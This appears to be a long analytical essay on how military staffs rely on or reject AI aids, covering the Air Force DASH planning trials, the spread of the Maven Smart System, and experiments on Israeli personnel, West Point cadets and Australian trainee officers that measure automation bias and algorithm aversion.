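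The people harmed by a mistake may not be better off, because L includes only the operator's loss. Suppose that in the first case a wrong output makes everyone together lose 600 minutes, of which the operator loses 60. The average total loss is then 60 minutes from accepting and 13 from checking, so someone who cared about the total would check, but the operator still accepts. The gap between the operator's loss and the total would be much wider if the mistake were a strike on the wrong house.

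In the fourth case, time pressure doubles the penalty for each minute spent checking or working by hand. The operator then accepts software that is wrong half the time. This could help explain why disuse and over-reliance both occur with similar software. An F-35 maintainer on a quiet base has time to keep a spreadsheet, but a targeting cell with a long queue can't go back to working by hand.

Hidden errors also matter in this model, because operators act on the error rate they believe in. Someone who thinks p is 0.1 will accept the output even if p is really 0.5. Checks can also miss subtle errors. If a check in the second case catches only half the errors, the average time lost rises to 32.5 minutes, because the operator spends time on the check and still loses time to the errors it misses. Checking is then the worst of the three options. If the software is so opaque that checking means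 redoing the task, checking can never be faster than working by hand, so the operator has to choose between trusting the software and ignoring it.

Some experiments on civilians fit this picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes tests in which online workers relied less on wrong predictions when a correct answer earned them more money, or when the explanation was simpler than the task. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning problems to 1,372 people across three experiments and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even after errors.

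Those figures imply that consulting the chatbot would help people on average unless it was wrong more than about 62 percent of the time, assuming the two effects stayed the same at every error rate. The worry is that people could not tell which answers to reject. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants were far more likely to override wrong advice when the researchers paid them for each correct answer and told them immediately how they had done. Faulty advice still lowered their accuracy, and officers who never learn whom a strike killed don't get that feedback.

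Other results fit the model less well. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure could either improve or worsen people's reliance on AI. This may be because high stakes give people reason both to be careful and to hurry, so the fourth case is only one possible response. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this happened even when the advice was wrong and the experimenters rewarded accuracy. An analyst affected this way might label a vehicle when it would be more sensible to ask for another picture.

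The model leaves out habit, fear of blame and orders. Someone who has clicked "accept" 500 times may not weigh the options the next time. An officer may face harder questions for a mistake made by overruling the software than for an equally serious one made by following it, which encourages acceptance. Another unit may instead blame officers for approvals they cannot explain. Orders can remove the choice, as they may have done in Gaza.

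The model also assumes that work done by hand is free of errors, which is sometimes badly wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle more safely than they can. A pilot who took the stick anyway would be disusing the automation.

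### Plans that nobody can verify in advance

Applying the model requires a probability that the output is wrong. This is meaningful for a picture labelled "tank", since someone can in principle go and look, but it is less clear what it means for a plan to be wrong. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues that reliability is therefore a poor standard for AI that plans operations or predicts what an enemy will do. The best plan available may still have failed, and one based on a false pattern may have succeeded by luck.

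Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution, however much data a staff collects. Pfaff treats the enemy's location as a puzzle and the enemy's intentions as closer to a mystery. For mysteries, Pfaff would ask how well the whole system of people and machines fits the situation.

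When a staff plans a river crossing, for example, representational fit means that the system shows the bridges, enemy guns and other relevant facts accurately and in a form the staff can understand. Inferential fit means that the people and software together produce a plausible explanation of why the enemy has left one bridge standing, rather than just repeating a pattern from old data. Output and adaptive fit means that the explanation supports a timely decision and that the staff revise it when scouts report something unexpected. Commanders would judge all three again in each planning cycle and look for signs that the system's picture was becoming less accurate.

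This describes good planning better than an accuracy score does, and it directs attention to whether people still change their minds. But it is hard to use as a safeguard, because Pfaff's commentary sets no threshold for good enough fit, and a staff that has already accepted a plausible plan may be a poor judge of its plausibility. The staff may also get no feedback until troops reach the river.

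Reliability still matters for the parts of a plan that can be checked. A staff can't know in advance whether a route will surprise the enemy, but it can check whether the aircraft have enough fuel to fly it. People who discover that an AI planner gets the fuel wrong may stop using it simply because it makes mistakes. If it always gets the fuel right, they may come to trust its guesses about the enemy too.

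### What the trials found

The best-known trials of AI planning tools are the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. They focus on the parts of a plan that evaluators can check. Software companies build tools for battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of human staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes. In the second, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

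Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the programme, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, reported that the software was as accurate as humans. These statements can both be true because human plans also contain errors. The companies had only two weeks to write their software, and a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

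The volume of output may be harder to fix. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. People would instead look at a short list, which software would probably choose. Talbert's concern about discarded options is therefore more pressing than it was when a staff produced three plans and could discuss them all.

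The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Humans working without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover such a complex scenario. Organisers also had to add weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them.

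Even allowing for this, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on human review as the safeguard. People whose own plans fail half the time may not recognise the 3 percent of AI plans that are invalid, and they may reject good plans by mistake. Checking a plan can be easier than writing one, so they might review plans better than their own record suggests. The published results don't include how often operators caught an invalid plan.

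Henley reports that scepticism was common among the operators at the start but that trust grew as they used the tools, which the rejection view would not predict. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the sceptics, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said that this had increased her trust. She treated them as drafts to improve rather than approving them unread. But the operators volunteered their views to Air Force public affairs staff during an event meant to promote teamwork with machines, so they may not be typical.

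Army trials used language models for slower staff work. At the Command and General Staff College, 14 students took about five hours to analyse a mission in the usual way, or about 70 person-hours. Two students with AI agents took two hours, or four person-hours, including an hour to set up the agents. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) rated the AI version as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended heavily on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. These ratings measured equivalence to the students' work rather than quality, and the article judged the AI's mission statements clearer than the students'. But the AI version lacked risk assessments because nobody had told the agents to include them, and a tired staff could miss that omission in a fluent briefing.

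The clearest example of a staff deferring to a flawed AI plan comes from a July 2025 war game at the Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that a team asked Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan early in the game. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The team noticed the problem about thirty minutes into play, yet one member still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay in correcting the plan nearly made the team lose the game.

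They describe this evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one might well have accounted for the resources, leaving the team no error to find. Still, the players knew the plan was flawed and one of them kept defending it, so discovering an error does not always end reliance on the machine. War on the Rocks has reported that language models help planning teams most when people are generating options. This use may be riskier than it sounds, because although a staff can discard a bad idea, the one in the war game came first and was hard to discard.

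The Air Force has since begun to link its tools. In May 2026 it ran a two-week experiment in which one AI tool identified objects, a second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third wrote courses of action. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time, the tools erred independently, and any error spoiled the plan, about 73 percent of the plans would be sound. A battle manager who saw only the finished plan would struggle to tell which tool had failed.

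Analysis of that experiment was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) described it, but Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour and that with the tool they could complete five or six in the same time. That leaves roughly ten minutes for each, including any checks. The team could instead have done two taskings and spent the rest of the hour looking for mistakes.

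## What the uptake of Maven does and does not show

The Air Force's battle managers tried AI planning tools because an experiment required it. Maven is a better test of whether soldiers take up AI aids in ordinary work, since more than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026. But its spread has been uneven, and the three views disagree about what that means. People who expect soldiers to reject AI aids can liken the staffs that still plan in PowerPoint to the F-35 maintainers who kept their own spreadsheets. But a staff may still be using PowerPoint because its Maven accounts haven't arrived or nobody has taught it anything else.

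### How Maven spread

Much of Maven took shape in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes how the corps developed it through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers find, choose and fire at practice targets. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The comparison sets exercises against a war, and it concerns efficiency, not how often each cell picked the right target. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

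Soldiers in the corps did not take to the software at first. One summed up the early view of AI for artillery as "This s--- don't work." Opinions improved with experience, and the corps's way of developing the software probably helped. The contractors' engineers worked beside soldiers in exercises, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse in changing weather, they worked with the developers to improve it.

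Operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, even after they had accepted the system. Probasco suggests that this scepticism was justified, and it fits the definition of calibrated reliance. An operator who turns off the detections but keeps working on the map still counts as a Maven user, so the number of users could rise while people stopped using the AI inside the system.

Officials have since given several rounded totals. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then managed the programme, put the number of users at about 20,000, four times as many as a year earlier. CSIS dates the 20,000 figure to May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000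 for that September. The totals imply these rates of growth:

| Period | Users | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to May 2025 | About 5,000 to 20,000 | 6 months |
| May 2025 to January 2026 | 20,000 to 50,000 | About 6 months |
| January to September 2026 | 50,000 to more than 100,000 | About 8 months, or somewhat less |

Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and these figures roughly support that. Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. The period that included the war added at least 50,000 users, compared with 30,000 in the period before, but the percentage growth seems to have been no higher. The totals don't separate people who work in Maven every day from people who log in once a month.

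The Pentagon's spending rose as well. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. A program of record has formal approval and its own place in the budget, so users can expect it to last. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

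These sums are evidence of what senior officials want. The Army also spent heavily on DCGS-A, and many analysts disliked it.

### What people do in it

The Pentagon has published no breakdown of Maven's users by rank, unit or task. When DefenseScoop asked about usage in the spring of 2026, Palantir referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. The evidence about who uses Maven, and for what, therefore consists of examples, mostly from officials and units reporting successes.

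Many of the examples do not involve targeting. An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has used Maven since October 2025 to track its personnel, equipment and property, so that commanders can see how ready it is to deploy. Its chief maintenance officer, Warrant Officer Charles Davis, built the tools after discovering the system on his own. "No one told me I couldn't," he said in DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* (Williamson, 2025) describes Army contracting staff using Maven in an exercise. Other users decide which intelligence the United States may share with allies, a slow process for which Maven provides a searchable library of the rules.

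There is just as little evidence about use at each level of command. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that two years earlier only corps and higher headquarters may have used some of the Army's data systems. He said use of systems such as Maven had since spread widely, in some cases down to platoons, which have a few dozen soldiers each. He did not say how many platoons used the software or what they used it for.

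Without a breakdown of users by task, a rising total could hide a good deal of disuse. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 users in January reviewed suggested targets, and that half of them stopped using Maven because the suggestions were poor. If 55,000 people then joined to file reports and count trucks, the total would still reach 100,000. It would also reach 100,000 if all the reviewers stayed and approved everything they saw, and 50,000 people joined. To learn whether people accept or check recommendations, we would need to know how many recommendations they saw, how long they looked at each, and how many wrong ones they rejected.

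Maven presumably records some of this, since the software handles a target from detection through approval to the strike. The Pentagon could publish review times and rejection rates without naming targets, although those figures would need careful interpretation. A rejection rate of 2 percent would be reassuring if 2 percent of the detections were wrong and reviewers rejected exactly those, but alarming if 20 percent were wrong.

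### Why some units use it less

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (August 2026) contains the most direct public complaint about uneven uptake. Unnamed sources said the Pentagon had disclosed little about its progress beyond "fragmented deployments" in the combatant commands. An official did not say whether all the commands could get the latest tools through Maven. The sources were talking about the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and headquarters across the services, a plan that can fall behind even if every soldier likes the software. Their complaint is evidence of poor integration and secrecy, but only weak evidence that soldiers distrust the software.

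Access has been unequal. The first contract named five combatant commands, so others had reason to start later. The Marine Corps is the best-documented case. According to its formal message to units, U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), the licence announced that September covered only people in listed commands who had an account on the military's secret network, and it left out the reserves for the time being. A Marine who qualified had to register with another agency, request a Maven account and wait for someone to review the request by hand.

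*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a conference on the system in August 2026, roughly 3 percent of an active force of about 170,000. Many of the other 97 percent had no suitable account, and many do work for which Maven offers little, so the figure does not show that they rejected it. The Corps has since removed some of the obstacles. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October 2026 the licence covered the reserves and every network that a Marine may use, including the unclassified one. If monthly use now rises steeply while the software stays much the same, lack of access probably explained much of the low use.

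Training has also lagged behind the software. In March 2026 the Army was still developing an eight-hour course for operators, and Stenson quotes Mike Clowser, who heads the training plan, as saying that units were getting Maven so fast that training had to catch up. In June instructors travelled to Puerto Rico to prepare the 166th Regional Support Group, a reserve unit that had no immediate access to the system. Twelve of its soldiers took courses from 1 to 6 June, and the unit's exercise began the next day. By then the basic operator course took six hours, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026).

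That course concentrates on maps and layers of data. The centre's description doesn't mention practice at recognising wrong detections, though instructors may cover it anyway. Patriot crews before 2003 had no such practice. Short training could therefore produce both behaviours in dispute. A soldier who gets lost in the menus will go back to PowerPoint. One who has learned which buttons to press, but not how the software fails, may approve whatever it suggests.

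Lack of training can look like distrust. After the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its separate portal for commercial chatbots, some troops told DefenseScoop they were wary of it because they had received little training or guidance. Better instruction might win over troops with that concern, but those who have seen the software fail repeatedly would need better software.

The format of a staff's data is another obstacle. Solano and Hellman, two officers who served in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, argue in *The Fight Begins With Format* that Army staffs keep using PowerPoint briefings and Excel calendars because they are familiar. They write about command software in general and don't mention Maven. When a plan changes, someone must correct each slide and calendar separately, and software can't easily combine a shape drawn on a slide with live reports of where units are. In a 2025 exercise, their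 brigade instead kept its plans in a database that fed its schedule, calendar and map at once.

Hellman helps to run the brigade's innovation team, so the article is partly an argument for his own work, but the cycle it describes is plausible. If a staff keeps its plans in slides, the software has little data to work with and is not much use, so the staff has good reason to keep using slides. This can happen even if nobody doubts the quality of the AI's recommendations, and most of the staff may never have seen one.

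Local leaders can break the cycle. I Corps, another large Army headquarters, introduced Maven in just six weeks. Two of its officers, Dan Gregorio and Andy Knight, explained how in a podcast for War Room, the Army War College's online journal, and reported that the staff's processing time had fallen by half. War Room describes leadership as perhaps the most important factor in adopting new technology. In the 18th Airborne Corps, General Michael Kurilla judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, not by whether they had finished planned features, so they were free to drop what soldiers didn't need.

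These cases support the view that organisations shape how soldiers treat automation, but they can't show how much leadership matters by itself. A commander who pushes Maven hard probably also gets accounts, engineers and training sooner than others. The reports we have also come from headquarters where adoption went well. A corps that tried Maven and returned to spreadsheets would be less likely to discuss it publicly.

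Some of the pressure also came from below. Before the Marine Corps bought Maven, one of its main combat forces, the I Marine Expeditionary Force, submitted an urgent request for an AI-enabled command system. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing "because people like it." Her team had interviewed soldiers who used the system and watched them work, which gives her opinion some weight, but those soldiers belonged to an unusually enthusiastic corps.

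Evidence of distrust would be soldiers who have an account, enough training and usable data but still prefer to work another way. The clearest public examples are the special operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven's first software and the 18th Airborne operators who disabled algorithms whose performance was declining. Both groups were reacting to poor accuracy, so neither example shows that soldiers reject good advice because it comes from a machine. For most of the units that use Maven little or not at all, there is too little public information to tell whether distrust plays any part, but access and training alone could explain much of the difference in use between units.

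### When the older systems are gone

The Pentagon is also removing the alternatives that soldiers could use to avoid Maven. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, roughly estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, though Defense One does not list them. The Army's older command-post system, which Maven is replacing, needed its own stacks of servers, whereas Maven needs only a licence.

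Soldiers who avoided the older systems usually had another way to do the job. Once an organisation removes the alternatives, uptake is no longer good evidence that soldiers approve of a system. A prediction that soldiers will openly abandon Maven could then fail even if many of them dislike it.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in this direction with its mandatory reporting application, ODIN. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) told commanders that they "must activate" their Maven licences, which suggests that some had not done so. The 5,500 Marines who used Maven in the month before the August conference probably included some who logged in only to file these reports.

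ODIN also changes what a report contains. Units used to write narrative reports, which each headquarters combined and passed up. They now make structured entries on matters such as personnel, equipment and supplies, and AI gathers the entries into a single dashboard, according to the U.S. Marine Corps (2026). This should save a lot of time. But in a narrative, an officer could write that nine of ten trucks were running and that two of the nine would probably break down on a long march. Unless the form has room for remarks, the dashboard will show nine running trucks and leave out the warning about the two.

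A Marine who resents ODIN can't easily refuse to report, but could enter last week's figures again. Army mechanics did something similar with their timesheets. There is no public evidence that Marines are doing this with ODIN, which is only a few months old. Signs of it would include identical entries week after week, suspiciously round numbers, and private spreadsheets with different totals.

ODIN may produce better data than the timesheets did. It fills in some entries automatically from existing databases, so an honest report takes less work. Commanders also get a current picture of their own units in return for reporting, which the mechanics did not get from filling in timesheets.

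Automatic entry moves part of the problem into the databases. Solano and Hellman want a maintenance officer to be able to click on a vehicle's symbol on the map and see its repair history, taken from the Global Combat Support System–Army, where the mechanics made their token entries. They call such records the institutional source of truth but concede that updates may be slow. The two officers rightly praise a design in which a single entry updates every product, but a wrong entry will also reach every product. A commander who would have questioned a mechanic's scribbled figure may accept it when it appears on a clean map beside live drone video.

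Separate systems gave people some chance of noticing such errors, because two systems might show different things. Combining them could remove that warning, particularly if several displays draw on the same faulty record and so appear to confirm one another. Two Patriot batteries produced a similar false agreement in 2003. But Maven also lets users switch different kinds of data on and off over the same map, so an analyst can compare a radar contact with a video image in seconds. When the sources were in different rooms, sometimes as printouts, the analyst might never have made the comparison.

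It is also doubtful how much checking the old arrangement allowed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Cukor has an obvious interest in making the old arrangement look inefficient, and the figures are surely rough. Taken literally, they leave 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour shift. Even if Maven only halved the time spent collecting data, it would free almost five hours, enough to examine every doubtful target far more closely than before.

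The officers from I Corps say their staff now have more time to think. How analysts elsewhere use the time depends on what their commanders ask for. A headquarters could produce the same number of targets and check each one for longer, or produce many more and check each for as long as before. It could also cut most of its analysts, which the comparison between 2,000 people and 20 might tempt it to do.

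## What experiments on soldiers and cadets found

Experiments can show whether people catch bad advice, because researchers decide which advice is wrong. Counts of Maven's users cannot show this, even for analysts who have time to check its suggestions. Researchers can also attribute the same advice to a machine or to a person and see whether people treat it differently. Several recent studies have tested or surveyed military people. Participants mostly did not defer to AI, and in the largest study they were warier of it than of human advice. This counts against the view that soldiers will approve whatever AI recommends. But the participants worked in conditions very unlike those of a targeting cell, and the reported figure for how often West Point cadets rejected good advice is probably a large overestimate.

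### Strikes recommended by a machine

The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech built a close replica of an AI targeting aid and ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

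Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap, which could be small even if the evidence for it is strong. If each experiment split about 1,000 people into two equal groups, asked each person about one strike, and found that roughly half approved, a gap of just over six percentage points would be statistically significant.

The comparison with human advice is a strength of the study, because algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice where one would accept equally good advice from a person. But some participants may have believed that an intelligence officer is right more often than the software, in which case their preference would reflect a judgement about accuracy that could be correct. And if reviewers are most reluctant when many civilians might die, they are being careful where a mistake would do the most harm.

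An approval rate is also a poor measure of how well people catch errors. Suppose reviewers see 100 recommended strikes, ten of them wrong, and approve 70. Careful reviewers might have rejected all ten wrong strikes and 20 sound ones. Reviewers who rejected 30 at random would have caught about three of the wrong ones and approved the other seven. The approval rate is 70% in both cases, so reviewers who distrust a machine enough to reject many of its recommendations may still not be checking them.

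The result seems to contradict reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds each. But if Israeli personnel are wary of AI when they can decide freely, those hasty approvals more likely came from orders and pressure than from a natural deference to machines.

Another possible reason for the difference is that some participants were wary of looking like the officers in reports about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza. The researchers' project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, refers to those reports, so the experiments probably came after the controversy had begun.

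### What explanations change

The gap between human and AI advice shrank when participants could see more of the information behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations, while Shereshevsky says more detailed information eliminated the gap. Both could be right if the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

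The finding fits what Israeli reserve officers said in interviews, that analysts wanted reasons they could defend to a superior. It suggests that designers can make an aid more acceptable by showing its evidence. It is less clear that showing evidence improves decisions. Suppose the software flags a man because his phone has twice been at a weapons store and is linked to a chat group with known militants. One officer reads this and asks who was carrying the phone. Another finds the two facts more persuasive than a score alone and approves at once. The evidence makes both officers more willing to use the aid, but only the first might discover that the man had given the phone to his brother.

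In their comparison of West Point cadets with civilians, Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that automation bias falls most when a design makes users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. To find out whether the explanations shown to the Israeli participants encouraged critical checking or misplaced trust, researchers would need to attach the same explanations to wrong recommendations and count how many people approved those recommendations.

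### Following wrong advice

The West Point experiment did include wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds per aircraft. After a cadet answered, a supposed team member usually offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

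Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers measured errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where all three features were visible and people could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

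These percentages make following wrong advice look rarer than it was, because the totals apparently include trials in which the advice was correct. Four of the experiment's nine conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should produce about 524 AI trials, close to the reported 516. The advice was correct in two of those four conditions, which leaves about 258 trials in which a cadet could have followed wrong advice:

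20 / 258 ≈ 7.8 percent

The same calculation for civilians gives 18.0 percent. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and beliefs about and background in AI. It produced very similar rates, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The adjusted rates are higher mainly because the researchers removed the correct-advice trials from the denominator. A cadet who received wrong advice followed it about one time in twelve. The sample was small, so the plausible range for cadets is 4.4 to 12.1 percent, but that is still entirely below the range for civilians.

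Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they can't prove it. Skill at the task may also have mattered. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer, so it is sensible for them to follow an adviser who might know more. The difference between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

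The samples also differed in other ways. The course director invited 529 cadets, but fewer than half completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. AI had also become far more familiar in the three years between the surveys. The public sample was 57 percent female and the cadet sample 28 percent, although sex did not predict errors in the regression.

Cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 percent). The civilians' rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Elsewhere the paper gives a higher overall rate for both groups, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. Responding to evidence of quality is part of calibrated reliance, but the experiment could not test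 whether the cadets' trust matched the adviser's real accuracy, because the researchers had randomised the advice so that both advisers were right about half the time.

### Refusing correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They had predicted a lower rate for cadets, so they count this as evidence against their hypothesis. On the face of it, cadets discarded good advice eleven times as often as they followed bad advice.

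The counts make that reading very unlikely. The 44.4 percent is 229 of the 516 trials, but the AI gave correct advice in only about 258. If cadets had refused correct advice in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong in at least 89 percent of the correct-advice trials. Yet they had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice. In most of the 229 trials, the cadet had probably already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was no answer to change.

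A rough reconstruction shows how much this could matter. It assumes that cadets did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, and that nobody changed an answer that matched the AI's.

| AI's advice | Cadet's first answer | Trials | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 199 | Nothing to change, but apparently counted as aversion |
| Correct | Wrong | 59 | About 30 refuse the advice and 29 accept it |
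| Wrong | Right | 199 | 20 follow the advice and 179 refuse it |
| Wrong | Wrong | 59 | The cadet has already made the AI's mistake |

On these assumptions, cadets refused correct advice in about half the cases where it would have helped them. The estimate is sensitive to the first assumption. If time pressure had reduced their accuracy to 60 percent, they would have refused such advice nearly three-quarters of the time. The paper's appendix doesn't report how often the cadets' first answers disagreed with the AI, so the true rate is unclear.

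The similarity between cadets and civilians may be misleading too. If civilians' first answers were right only 52 percent of the time, as they were during practice, they rejected correct advice in about four-fifths of the cases where it would have helped. Cadets would then have been less averse to advice than civilians, as the researchers had predicted. The totals would look alike only because more of the cadets' first answers needed no change.

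Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, so even a real refusal of AI advice may not come from distrust of machines. The cadets rarely changed their answers, whether the advice came from an AI (6.5 percent of trials) or a human (6.1 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. By the stricter definition of algorithm aversion, the Israeli personnel showed it and the West Point cadets did not. The two groups also faced different tasks. The Israeli personnel had to decide whether to approve a strike, and so whether to kill, while the cadets answered questions about an aircraft's wing shape, which has a right answer that anyone can check.

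### Labels that changed nothing

The West Point cadets formed an opinion before they saw the AI's advice, whereas Maven's users see its yellow boxes first. Older experiments on combat identification suggested that advice is harder to resist when people see it before forming their own opinion. An Australian experiment came closer to Maven's design by putting the AI's labels in the picture.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners controlling a remote weapon. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and could fire by clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. In one series the stranger carried a rifle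 or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. What the stranger carried mattered far more. In the first series, cadets made many more mistakes when it was a camera, shooting people they should have spared. If the researchers used the standard statistical model for such choices, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera.

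Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes. If cadets ignored an accurate label and shot someone holding a camera, that would be disuse with grave consequences. In the sharper footage, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, for a decision that cadets got right half the time. In the second series, cadets were already right about 95 percent of the time by the same model's estimate, so labels could hardly have helped.

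The experimenters had also warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which Dobos and colleagues think may have led some to ignore them altogether. Such a warning is hard to use without an error rate, because people can't know whether to expect one mistake in five labels or one in 500. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may also rely on their own eyes over information from an unfamiliar technology, even when they think the information is probably accurate.

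This preference may be weaker in a targeting cell. Each Australian clip drew attention to one stranger, whom the cadet could watch for several seconds. A targeting analyst may examine only the places the software has marked, and so could still depend on it to find objects even if willing to overrule its labels on visible ones.

### What officers say they would trust

Surveys can cover situations that are difficult to stage, but they record stated opinions rather than behavior. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The versions varied at random in nine features, and the officers rated their trust from one to five after each version. Lushenko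 converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one and estimated how much each feature changed them.

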